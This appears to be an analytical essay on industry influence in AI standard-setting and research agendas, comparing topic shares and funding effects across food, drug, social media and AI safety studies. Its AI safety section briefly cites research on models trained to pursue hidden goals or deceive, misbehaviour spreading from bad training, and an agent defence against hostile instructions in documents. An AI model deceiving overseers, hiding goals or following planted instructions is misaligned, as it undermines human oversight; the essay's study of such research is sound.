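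These figures fit the claim that industry has a strong position in national committees. But three countries can't represent all of Europe, especially as the Observatory could study only countries where it could get information. The figures also don't show how a committee reached its position. Companies may also disagree, as when a carmaker that buys AI systems wants stricter rules than the company that sells them.

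Counting a company's committee members doesn't show how they are spread across countries. Five employees on the German committee can influence one national position, but five employees on different national committees can influence five. An anonymous expert told the Observatory about seeing people from seven countries express very similar opinions, then realising they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled one company's experts from different countries defending each other's comments. A good study would therefore record both how many people each company sends and how many national committees it belongs to.

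Small companies and campaign groups can rarely do this. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard-setting, but they have no vote. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for work on all standards, of which AI is a small part.

Membership is also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If 50 of a committee's 100 members and four of its five writers worked for companies, industry's share would be 50% by membership and 80% by authorship. Attendance records would help identify the active members, but they are in the confidential minutes.

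### Who chairs and who edits

Leadership posts are easier to study than membership because fewer people hold them and those people are better known. Microsoft employees regularly lead the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21. The head of a delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed, so these posts don't give Microsoft control of three countries' votes. But a leader can affect how others respond. One JTC 21 expert told the Observatory that a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

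Companies don't hold all the important posts. Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded organisations, leads the working group responsible for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are some of the main standards for the Act. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. A study should therefore list every post and who holds it, not just those held by companies, and give more weight to posts with control over a draft than to those that mainly organise meetings.

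The Observatory also criticises Microsoft for hosting a JTC 21 meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024, and notes that Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission replies that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. Hosting is worth recording as in-kind support, but it is weak evidence of influence on a standard.

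Companies appear to hold more of the posts in SC 42, the international AI committee run jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). When the Observatory wrote its report, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and its working group leaders included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. The Observatory found named editors for seven of the international standards relevant to JTC 21. Six of these editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

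Membership data for SC 42 are much worse. People who had worked in both committees told the Observatory that SC 42 was almost entirely made up of large technology companies, but the Observatory found no participation figures for ISO more recent than a 2004 study. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of the participants, academics less than a tenth and non-governmental organisations 3%. The study predates SC 42 by more than a decade, so it can't confirm what the interviewees said.

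### Following comments and wording

The international committee matters in Europe because CEN and CENELEC often adopt or adapt its standards. In 2024, JTC 21's chair published a progress chart showing that more than a third of the standards in preparation were highly or very highly similar to international ones. A company's wording can reach a European standard this way even if the company never proposed it in JTC 21. If half of a European standard copied an international one, and a company had written a fifth of the copied text, the company would have written 10% of the European standard, but that 10% would not show up in a comparison that began with JTC 21's first draft.

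The best-documented dispute over wording concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A Microsoft employee edited it in SC 42, then became JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European standard. According to an expert who worked in both committees, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to use 42001 to meet the EU AI Act's quality management requirements.

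They did not succeed. The international standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the international definition of risk would have let companies balance profit against human rights. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what suited the Act and changing the rest. The Commission also ruled 42001 unsuitable for this purpose.

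Microsoft held the editor's post in both committees and the companies' preferred text still failed, which is a good reason not to treat leadership posts as proof of influence. But the dispute delayed work on the European standard by more than a year, and some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted such delays. A study of surviving wording would count the dispute as a defeat for the companies and miss any benefit they got from the delay. Researchers should also record how long each dispute lasted and who raised the objections. They would need the minutes to do this, and to check whether anyone was deliberately causing delay.

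A study should also report both the rate at which a committee accepts each group's comments and the number it accepts. Suppose companies submit 600 comments on a draft and civil society groups submit 60, and the committee accepts half of each. The acceptance rate is 50% for both, but companies have changed the text 300 times and civil society groups 30 times.

Measurements of participation should also separate important changes from minor ones. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so changing one word can matter more than many grammatical corrections. Someone active in both committees told the Observatory that requirements cost industry a lot of money, and that lobbying by technology companies often kept international standards at the level of recommendations. A simple way to test this would be to count the requirements in each draft. The claim would gain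 support if requirements became recommendations mainly after comments from companies, and not just as often after comments from governments.

### Committees with open records

Other standards bodies publish enough for researchers to apply these measures. 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards, publishes the documents that companies submit to its meetings and records the outcome of each. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, publishes its mailing-list discussions and successive drafts, which usually list the authors' employers. A researcher can count a company's proposals, see which ones the group accepted, and often trace a sentence from its first appearance to the final standard.

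A company can split one idea into five documents to look more active in these records, so it makes sense to group documents on the same idea before counting them. Several companies may also sign a proposal that only one of them wrote. Still, anyone can check the counts, which isn't possible with interviews about closed meetings.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards under two UN agencies, is a closer model for JTC 21 because countries send delegations to it. Its meeting reports list the delegates and usually their employers. Researchers can find food company employees in government delegations and count how many countries' delegations include staff from the same company. JTC 21 could publish a similar list without releasing any drafts.

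The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the member list of the AI safety consortium it launched in 2024, which began with more than 200 organisations. From this list, it is easy to calculate the share of members that are companies. But the list doesn't show how many people each organisation sends, so a large developer that sends thirty engineers counts the same as a small charity that misses most meetings.

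### The EU code of practice

JTC 21's standards cover high-risk uses of AI. The EU dealt with the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT through a separate, voluntary code of practice. That code is probably a better place to look for the influence of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which the Observatory names as a member of JTC 21.

The code shows why researchers should measure access as well as participation. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Model developers were a small minority by headcount, but they had their own workshops with the academics and other experts who chaired the process, and other participants couldn't attend. A study could record how many hours each group spent with the chairs and how many organisations shared that time. If five developers shared ten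 hours and 500 other organisations shared twenty, the average would be two hours per developer and less than three minutes for each of the others.

The Observatory described the process shortly after the first draft came out in November 2024, so its account is evidence that access was unequal, but not of how companies used their access. Two of the chairs, Bengio and Nuria Oliver, defended that draft, arguing that developers would have to follow some basic rules and reduce risks they are uniquely placed to address. Later drafts and the final version of July 2025 are public, so researchers can compare them with companies' published positions and check whether the text moved towards those positions more often than towards other groups' views. The comparison wouldn't show what companies said privately in the workshops.

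### Expertise and disclosure

The Commission makes a reasonable case for having companies on JTC 21. Turning a law into technical specifications takes people who know how AI systems work. Companies will also be the main users of the standards, which can protect people only if engineers can apply them. The Commission also says that more experts in law and fundamental rights take part in JTC 21 than in work on other product safety standards. Civil society participants told the Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups.

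The Commission's review is a further safeguard. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found several kinds of problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. Seven officials also follow JTC 21's work as observers. This oversight makes it harder for a company to add a definition that favors it without the Commission noticing. It helps less where the Act is vague, because officials will find several interpretations acceptable, and a company only needs to get its preferred one into the draft.

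The need for expertise doesn't justify keeping the experts' employers secret. The Observatory asked the Commission to publish members' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests, with rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI providers from JTC 21. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but none of the Observatory's four specific requests would require a ban on company staff.

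The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Standards bodies sell most of the standards they write, so free drafts could plausibly cost them money. A list of employers seems much less likely to reduce sales. The Commission said only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model of disclosing a group's composition would have to be assessed.

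In the statement that the Commission attached to its reply, CEN and CENELEC mostly set out the existing rules. They stress that the public can comment on drafts before the vote, and say they have done more than usual to inform people about AI standards. They cite a website, a LinkedIn group and an ETUC-coordinated newsletter with about 500 subscribers. That newsletter, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), states that ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

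### The Ombudsman's inquiry

These arguments reached the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, after the Observatory complained about the Commission in July 2025. She opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked how many members of JTC 21 represented industry, consultancies, public authorities, civil society and universities. She also asked to inspect a list of members with their affiliations. The Commission answered that it had no official statistics and that the list on CEN and CENELEC's platform didn't give members' employers.

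The dispute was partly about how far the EU's duty of openness extends. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them. The Commission argued that the ruling applies only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, so drafts, minutes and membership lists can stay closed. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court hadn't decided whether the public interest might also require access to those documents. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had the legal means to demand more transparency.

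The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration by the Commission. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's role. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with that request. The decision doesn't settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21. Answering that would require the membership data the Observatory had asked for.

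New legislation may produce some of those data. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October the Commission proposed new transparency requirements for standards bodies and stronger duties to include small businesses, civil society, academics and public authorities. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to agree. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, and allow wider use of specifications written elsewhere. If AI companies shifted their efforts to those organisations, industry's share of JTC 21's members could fall while its influence on the rules stayed the same.

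## Whether industry-tied research studies different topics

To test for an agenda effect, a study has to compare the topics of papers with and without industry ties, then work out why they differ.

### Comparing topic shares

Suppose a sample contains 300 papers with industry ties and 700 without, and some papers in each group study a particular topic.

| | On the topic | On other topics | Total | Share on the topic |
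|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied papers | 60 | 240 | 300 | 20% |
| Untied papers | 70 | 630 | 700 | 10% |
| All papers | 130 | 870 | 1,000 | 13% |

Tied papers are twice as likely as untied ones to study this topic. The odds ratio is slightly higher, at (60/240) ÷ (70/630) = 2.25. Economists who study where industries cluster use the **location quotient**, which divides a group's share by the share in the whole sample. For tied papers, it is 20% ÷ 13%, or 1.54. A value above 1 means that the topic is more common among tied papers than in the whole sample.

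The location quotient has a ceiling because the whole sample includes the tied papers. In a sample of 1,000 papers, 300 of them with ties, the quotient would be 1,000 ÷ 300, or 3.3, if every paper on the topic had a tie. In a field where half of all papers have ties, it can't exceed 2, so quotients from different fields aren't directly comparable.

Researchers also miss many ties, mostly because authors don't disclose them. Suppose they mistake half of the tied papers on each topic for untied ones. They would count 150 tied papers, with 30 (20%) on the topic, and 850 apparently untied papers, with 100 (11.8%) on the topic. The ratio of the two shares falls from 2.0 to 1.7 because the comparison group now contains tied papers. The location quotient stays at 1.54, so it is a good choice when records are poor.

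Both measures are unreliable if authors are less open about their ties on a sensitive topic. If the researchers identified only 20 of the 60 tied papers on the topic but 130 of the 240 on other topics, the shares would be 13.3% for papers identified as tied and 12.9% for the rest, and a twofold difference would have almost disappeared.

Small samples also make estimates less precise. In the full sample, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.0 runs from about 1.5 to 2.7. With a tenth as many papers, it would run from 0.7 to 5.5, so the same difference could easily be due to chance.

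The number of papers on each topic is worth reporting along with the shares, because shares always add up to 100%. If companies paid for 100 extra papers on training methods and nobody else changed their plans, the share of papers about discrimination would fall, although the number of them would stay the same.

### Food and drug research

In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review (a survey of the existing research on a question) of how companies influence research agendas. In 19 of the 36 studies they found, researchers had analysed topics by sponsor, and companies tended to favour work on products they could sell. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) gives the example of medical companies, which tend to fund research on profitable drugs and devices.

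Another seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These studies are better evidence of intent, because they describe companies setting research agendas to support their policy positions and protect themselves from lawsuits. The last ten studies asked researchers about their own experience. Researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied work, and those who accepted industry money tended to view industry's role more favourably than those who didn't.

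Fabbri's own studies of nutrition show how hard the comparison is. In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017) examined 213 trials of diets for obesity. They report that 33.1% of industry-funded trials addressed dietary behaviour, compared with 66.9% of the others. These figures add up to 100%, which may be a coincidence, but they may instead be the shares of dietary-behaviour trials with and without industry funding. In that case, they would show little unless we also knew what share of all 213 trials had industry funding.

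In a companion paper with the same main title, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero looked at 121 observational studies and found no statistically significant difference in topics. Few of the studies were industry-funded, so the comparison could have missed a large difference. Of the industry-funded studies, 37.5% were about nutrients and 31.3% about foods, which would correspond to 6 and 5 studies out of 16.

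In *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Holland and Bero (2018) started from the funders because so few papers disclosed food industry money. They searched the websites of ten large food companies for research projects, then looked for the resulting papers. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre owned by Mars gave enough detail. These two funders' 37 projects led to 204 papers, of which 63 disclosed no funding or conflict of interest involving the company, so a search of funding statements would have classed them as independent.

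The overall figures, 41% on physical activity and 11% on highly processed food, combine companies whose papers covered very different topics. Of Mars's 24 papers, 23 were about nutrients and one was about physical activity. Of Coca-Cola's 180 papers, 82 (46%) were about physical activity. An AI study should likewise report results for each developer separately, since OpenAI and Meta may want different things from research.

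These percentages fit the suspicion that Coca-Cola wanted to draw attention away from sugary drinks, but they don't show that its researchers studied an unusual mix of topics, because Fabbri and colleagues had no comparison group of independent papers. If 46% of independent research on obesity and health also concerned physical activity, the location quotient would be 1.

*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* instead maps a whole field, using 95,415 articles published in 30 leading biomedical journals between 1999 and 2018. The researchers drew one set of maps of institutions that often publish together and another of phrases that often appear together. To decide which links to draw, they compared the number of joint appearances with the number expected by chance. For example, if one institution accounts for 1% of all appearances and another for 2%, they would appear together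 by chance in about 0.02% of cases.

Five drug companies were among the 200 leading institutions in each decade. They had 15 direct links to other institutions in the first decade and 32 in the second. Roche's links rose from one to 11, spread over four clusters of institutions. Molecular and cell biology accounted for 40% of the most common phrases and cancer for 15%, while germs and environmental causes of disease each accounted for about 1% or less. The researchers conclude that drug companies help to set the agenda.

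The maps support a weaker claim, that drug companies work closely with the universities that dominate these journals. Ideas can pass in either direction between them, as the researchers acknowledge. Links between clusters also became more common across the whole network, so part of the companies' gain may reflect a general rise in collaboration. Six of the 30 journals specialise in cancer, which would put cancer high on the list regardless of what companies wanted. The researchers leave for later the obvious next step of comparing the topics of the companies' own papers with those of all other papers.

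### Social media research

Bak-Coleman and colleagues made that comparison for social media research. They grouped their 295 papers by **bibliographic coupling**, which links papers that cite the same sources, and got five topics: misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. If ties were unrelated to topic, about 49% of the papers on each topic would have an industry tie. The share was higher for misinformation sharing, low for platform dynamics and close to 49% for the other three.

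This is the pattern to expect if companies prefer research that attributes problems to users over research that might expose harm caused by their platforms. The mental health result fits less well. Meta faces lawsuits over its effects on teenagers, so a company steering researchers away from subjects that could damage it would presumably avoid this topic too. Yet industry ties in mental health research were about as common as average.

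A few teams could also account for much of the difference. Researchers tend to cite the same sources from paper to paper, so a single productive team with industry support can make up much of one group. Counting each team once would show whether the pattern is widespread. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe platform dynamics as "underfunded by industry", but not every tie they counted involved money.

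### Companies and universities in AI research

The largest comparison for AI covers "responsible AI", meaning research on the technology's ethical, social and legal effects. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier to find responsible AI papers among those published from 2010 to 2022 by 100 universities and 1,771 companies with AI patents. It then compared the abstracts of 391 papers written entirely by company staff with those of 10,408 written entirely by academics.

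Companies wrote relatively more about explaining models' decisions and improving their accuracy. Academics wrote more about human rights, the environment and moral questions, and both groups wrote about privacy. Several methods of sorting the topics gave similar results. The difference also remained when the academic group was cut to about 400 papers, so the groups' unequal sizes don't explain it.

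In the study's second comparison, at ten mainstream AI conferences, company and academic papers covered largely similar topics, but the two groups' topics differed in research on AI's effect on society.

The difference in topics may come from hiring rather than industry influence, since universities employ philosophers, lawyers and sociologists, while AI companies mostly hire engineers. Comparing company papers only with those from computer science departments would test this. Ahmed and colleagues left out joint papers by companies and academics but kept academic papers with company funding. If those papers resemble the companies' own, the gap between company and independent research is larger than they measured.

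Companies also took up some topics after academics had introduced them, which suggests that they sometimes follow the research agenda instead of setting it. Still, their papers are heavily cited. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three main responsible AI conferences had a company author, compared with only about 20% to 23% of all papers there.

Ahmed and colleagues found that leading companies devoted a smaller share of their AI research to responsible AI than leading universities did. In the 9,439 generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues studied, however, safety and reliability made up 16% of the five developers' output and 12% of the six universities', under fractional counting. The two findings are compatible because Strauss and colleagues count alignment and model testing, which are the developers' main strengths. The choice of definition can therefore make the companies'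 priorities look better or worse.

Strauss and colleagues are more worried about what happens once people use the models. They searched titles and abstracts for eight risks and settings they consider neglected, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Dividing the counts for each topic by the totals of 1,527 company and 3,578 university papers gives shares and location quotients for seven of the eight. The eighth, copyright, had only five papers.

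| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Companies' location quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.44 |
| Medical settings | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.49 |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.67 |
| Advertising and hiring | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.91 |
| Audits and disclosure | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.06 |
| Factual and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.54 |

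The paper says that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but the table doesn't support such a general claim. Compared with universities, companies published little on misinformation and medicine, about as much on persuasion and audits, and twice as much on errors. Customers notice errors, so developers have a commercial reason to study them. The gap in medicine may exist because several of the universities run hospitals. Most of the company figures rest on fewer than ten papers, so one or two more could change them noticeably.

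Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, which would raise the companies' figures on some of the subjects, such as persuasion.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, estimated the share of three developers' research that concerns safety. A language model sorted the titles of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The safety share was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind.

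Readers objected that Finke had missed many safety posts because Anthropic publishes them on a separate alignment blog. He agreed that the analysis needed a second version. Another reader pointed out that DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which makes its safety share look small.

The most serious objection is that developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, of which 10 are about safety. If it publishes half of its safety projects and 5% of the rest, it will publish 5 safety papers and about 4.5 others. Safety would appear to be 53% of its research, although the true figure is 10%. A fall in safety's share of published papers could therefore mean that the company had become more open about its other work. Finke says his own estimate is accurate but doubts how well what it measures reflects what he wanted to know.

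### Topics within AI safety

The AI Safety Research Tracker includes 2,328 safety papers from the main machine-learning conferences, and 89% of them are about six topics: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). Dangerous-capability evaluations have 55 papers, monitoring 53, multi-agent safety 45, and scheming and deception 34. Control has only nine, model organisms five and biological risk three.

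The tracker's announcement gives topics and organisations separately, but its data are public, so anyone could combine them to calculate location quotients for each developer. The calculation should compare papers from the same year. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023, and most safety papers are more recent than that. If papers from all years were pooled, a developer that began publishing in 2024 would seem to avoid robustness even if its choices matched everyone else's in each year.

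Researchers would also be wise to choose a few topics in advance. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, testing 17 topics at the usual 5% level would give a 58% chance of at least one "significant" result.

Delaney and colleagues' catalogue of 80 papers, which covers January 2022 to July 2024, is currently the best breakdown of the safety topics developers study. It allows a rough comparison with the tracker.

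| Topic | Developers' papers in the catalogue | Conference papers in the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (in the tracker, alignment training and scalable oversight) | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness | 13% | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

The two sources cover different years and define their topics differently, and the tracker includes some of the developers' own papers, so only large differences between the sources are informative. Developers seem to publish more tests for dangerous capabilities. This is evidence against the idea that they simply avoid research that could hurt their business, since a bad result could delay a launch. But developers also choose which tests to run and publish, and a reassuring result can help sell the model.

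Delaney and colleagues used the catalogue to forecast which topics developers would continue to neglect. They judged each topic by whether research on it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful, as training on human feedback does. They named three topics with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design (building systems that are safe by construction, for example with formal proofs).

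The low counts don't show that developers avoided these topics more than anyone else. Multi-agent safety makes up 1.9% of the tracker's papers. If developers had chosen topics in the same proportions, there would be a 21% chance of finding no such papers among their 80. Model organisms, with one paper, makes up a larger share of the developers' papers than of the tracker's. Researchers at the main conferences also neglected both topics.

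The forecast has since held up unevenly, and for model organisms it looks wrong. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. That June, OpenAI published experiments on how training a model to give bad answers in one area can make it misbehave in others. Few such papers appear in the tracker, partly because developers publish many of them on their own websites. The tracker also lists each paper under only one topic, so a paper about a model trained to deceive might be listed under scheming instead.

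Strauss and colleagues still found a notable absence of company research on multi-agent safety in data up to March 2025. Later that year, Google DeepMind researchers wrote about the safety of large groups of agents. Developers now sell products in which several agents work together, so they have a commercial reason to study the subject.

Safety by design has probably changed least. In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, a system that limits what an AI agent can do if it reads a document containing hostile instructions. CaMeL protects against one kind of attack, which is far from proving that a model will behave well in general.

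These examples show that developers have begun work on the missing topics, but not how much of their research this work represents. Researchers could estimate that by repeating the catalogue's search for papers published since August 2024 and correcting for the share of each company's relevant papers that the search misses.

### Whether companies study what only they can study

The most natural innocent explanation for a difference in topics is that companies study what only they have the means to study, since they have models, computing power, and records of how people use their products. Self-interest would often lead them to the same topics. For example, training large models on human feedback takes a developer's resources and also improves its product, so a high company share of that research fits both explanations.

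Other topics can tell the two explanations apart:

| | Findings likely to help developers | Findings likely to hurt developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a developer's data or models** | Training the largest models on human feedback | Whether months of chatbot use make people dependent |
| **Open to outsiders** | Explaining the decisions of small public models | Whether public chatbots give dangerous medical advice |

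If access explains which topics companies study, they should have a high share of the research on dependence and a low share of the research on small public models. If self-interest explains it, the reverse should be true. Research on training with human feedback and on medical advice can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a high company share for human feedback and a low one for medical advice.

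Research on how chatbots affect their users fits the access explanation poorly. Developers hold the usage logs, while outsiders have had to rely on small collections of conversations that users shared or researchers gathered. Yet Strauss and colleagues credit developers with only 6 papers in the area of persuasion, flattery and addiction, compared with 16 from universities. They found none from either group on addiction itself or on relationships with chatbots.

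Developers might do this work and keep it private, to protect users' data or to avoid giving evidence to people who sue them. Privacy alone can't explain the gap, because they can publish when they want to. Anthropic released Clio, a tool for analysing users' conversations without exposing individuals. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional reliance on ChatGPT that drew on usage data. That study shows that developers sometimes publish on subjects that could embarrass them, but it isn't enough to establish that the subject is a priority for them.

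Social media research supports the same conclusion. A platform's owner can see how its design affects users far better than anyone else can, so the access explanation predicts many industry ties in research on platform dynamics. Ties there were sparse, but they were common in experiments on people sharing false headlines, which a researcher can run with an online survey and no help from Meta. This is some of the best evidence against the access explanation, although it can't distinguish an agenda effect from industrial selection.

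The evidence is weaker for explainability. Companies' responsible AI papers favour it even though outsiders can study it with public models, which suggests that usefulness matters more than access. But companies' patents rarely cite responsible AI research of any kind, and they might cite it more if companies were putting it into products. Within AI safety, interpretability also makes up about the same share of developers' papers as of conference papers.

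A proper test would have people who haven't seen the topic counts rate each topic on how much it depends on a developer's resources and, separately, on how much a bad result would hurt developers. The raters would need to have different views. Strauss and colleagues regard the focus on catastrophic risk as convenient for companies because it draws attention away from the harms of products already on sale. Others would say that evidence of catastrophic risk is the most damaging finding a developer could face.

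### A benchmark for priorities

Comparing tied papers with untied ones doesn't show whether either group covers topics in the right proportions. Suppose a topic should get 20% of a field's papers but gets 10% of the 300 tied papers and 5% of the 700 untied ones. The location quotient for tied papers is again 1.54, which suggests that industry favors the topic, although both groups neglect it. To show that a topic is neglected, a study needs a benchmark that doesn't depend on what researchers already study.

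Medicine has a rough benchmark for how much attention each topic deserves, which is the number of people each disease kills or disables. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* uses causes of death this way to argue that leading journals pay too little attention to infectious, respiratory and diarrhoeal diseases. AI safety has no equivalent. A benchmark built from incident databases and lawsuits, which record past harms, would give almost no weight to kinds of disaster that haven't happened yet. Strauss and colleagues rely partly on lawsuits to identify neglected risks, which helps explain why their list includes hallucinations and copyright but not biological weapons.

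Asking experts to rank the topics avoids that problem but introduces others. *AI Security Priorities (2026)* ranked areas of AI security research and policy by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and only two areas reached the top ten on both lists. A company could therefore follow one ranking and seem to ignore most of the other. Neither ranking gives the share of papers each area should receive, and an important problem may need only a few good studies.

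The experts' ties also matter. If half of them worked for developers, a close match between developers' research and the ranking would prove little. The organisers could publish separate rankings from experts with and without ties, and a large difference between the two would itself be informative.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* offers a simpler check. Bengio and colleagues mark references that come mostly from companies, so a reader can count the marks for each risk. If 60% of the references on one risk and 10% on another were marked, independent funders would have a reason to look at the first, regardless of how important each risk was, because they could pay for research to test evidence that comes mostly from companies.

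## Whether industry-tied research reaches more favourable conclusions

To test for a funding effect, researchers have to compare papers that address the same question. Otherwise, they could mistake a difference in topics for a difference in conclusions.

### Coding conclusions without seeing the sponsor

The standard design has four steps:

1. Choose one question and collect every paper that addresses it in a given period.
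2. Have one person record who paid for each paper, without reading its conclusions.
3. Have two other people, who can't see the sponsors, judge whether each conclusion favours the product.
4. Compare the share of favourable conclusions in sponsored and independent papers.

Hiding the sponsor from coders matters because many conclusions are ambiguous. Suppose there are 100 sponsored and 100 independent papers, and in each group 40 are clearly favourable and 20 could be read either way. A coder who expects sponsorship to bias results might count all 20 ambiguous sponsored papers as favourable and none of the independent ones. The coder would then find favourable conclusions in 60% of sponsored papers and 40% of independent ones, a risk ratio of 1.5, even though both groups have the same mix of conclusions.

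*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) applied this design to 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two researchers read only each article's abstract and discussion, with the title, authors and journal removed. They coded a conclusion as favourable if it reported a benefit, or no sign of an expected harm, and the text contained nothing negative about the drink. If they couldn't agree, they coded the conclusion as neutral. A third researcher classified the funding from a list of sponsors.

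The third researcher also noted whether a favourable conclusion would help or hurt the sponsor. For example, a negative finding about soft drinks would help a dairy group that sponsored the study. Lesser and colleagues found one such article and counted its unfavourable conclusion as favourable to the sponsor.

Only 111 of the 206 articles declared any funding, and 35 of those had mixed or unclear sponsors, so the main comparison covers 24 articles with only industry funding and 52 with no industry funding. The odds ratio for a favourable conclusion was 7.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.27 to 45.73. Lesser and colleagues describe industry-funded articles as "four to eight times more likely" to favour the sponsor, which again treats odds ratios as risk ratios. Among the experiments, none of the 16 industry-funded studies reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the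 19 others. The shares without an unfavourable conclusion were 100% and 63%, a risk ratio of 1.6.

Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, calls the study careful but points out that five of the articles were about outbreaks of food poisoning. Juice companies would not be expected to fund such research, so these articles added unfavourable findings to the independent group for reasons unrelated to bias. The question of whether a drink is good for you was too broad. AI safety studies could easily make the same mistake by comparing a developer's tests of its own model with academic papers about accidents.

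### Drug and device trials

The best evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies.

| What the papers compared | Risk ratio for industry-sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
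| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. This effect is much smaller than the sevenfold difference in reviews of passive smoking, and is a better guide to the typical funding effect. The last row means that sponsored studies more often draw conclusions that their own data don't support. If conclusions agreed with the data in 90% of independent studies, they would agree in about 75% of sponsored ones.

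AI safety research most resembles research on harms, where the evidence is weakest. Cochrane describes the harms results of industry-sponsored and other studies as similar, but only four papers compared them, and the confidence interval runs from about a third fewer favourable results in industry-sponsored studies to nearly three times as many. The review therefore doesn't show whether companies' safety findings are as reliable as everyone else's.

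### Why quality checks miss the difference

Differences in trial quality don't seem to explain the gap. Using standard checks, Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in whether researchers assigned patients at random, could predict who would get which treatment, lost patients to dropout, or reported every outcome they had planned to. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment).

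A trial can pass all of these checks and still favour the sponsor, because the checks cover how well researchers carried out the trial, not what they chose to test. A company could compare a full dose of its own painkiller with half the usual dose of a rival's, and with proper randomisation and blinding the trial would still pass. Something like this probably happens with statins, which lower cholesterol. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) reports that when companies fund trials of one statin against another, the results favour the sponsor's statin. Two rival drugs can't each be better than the other, so some of these results must come from choices about trial design or about what to publish.

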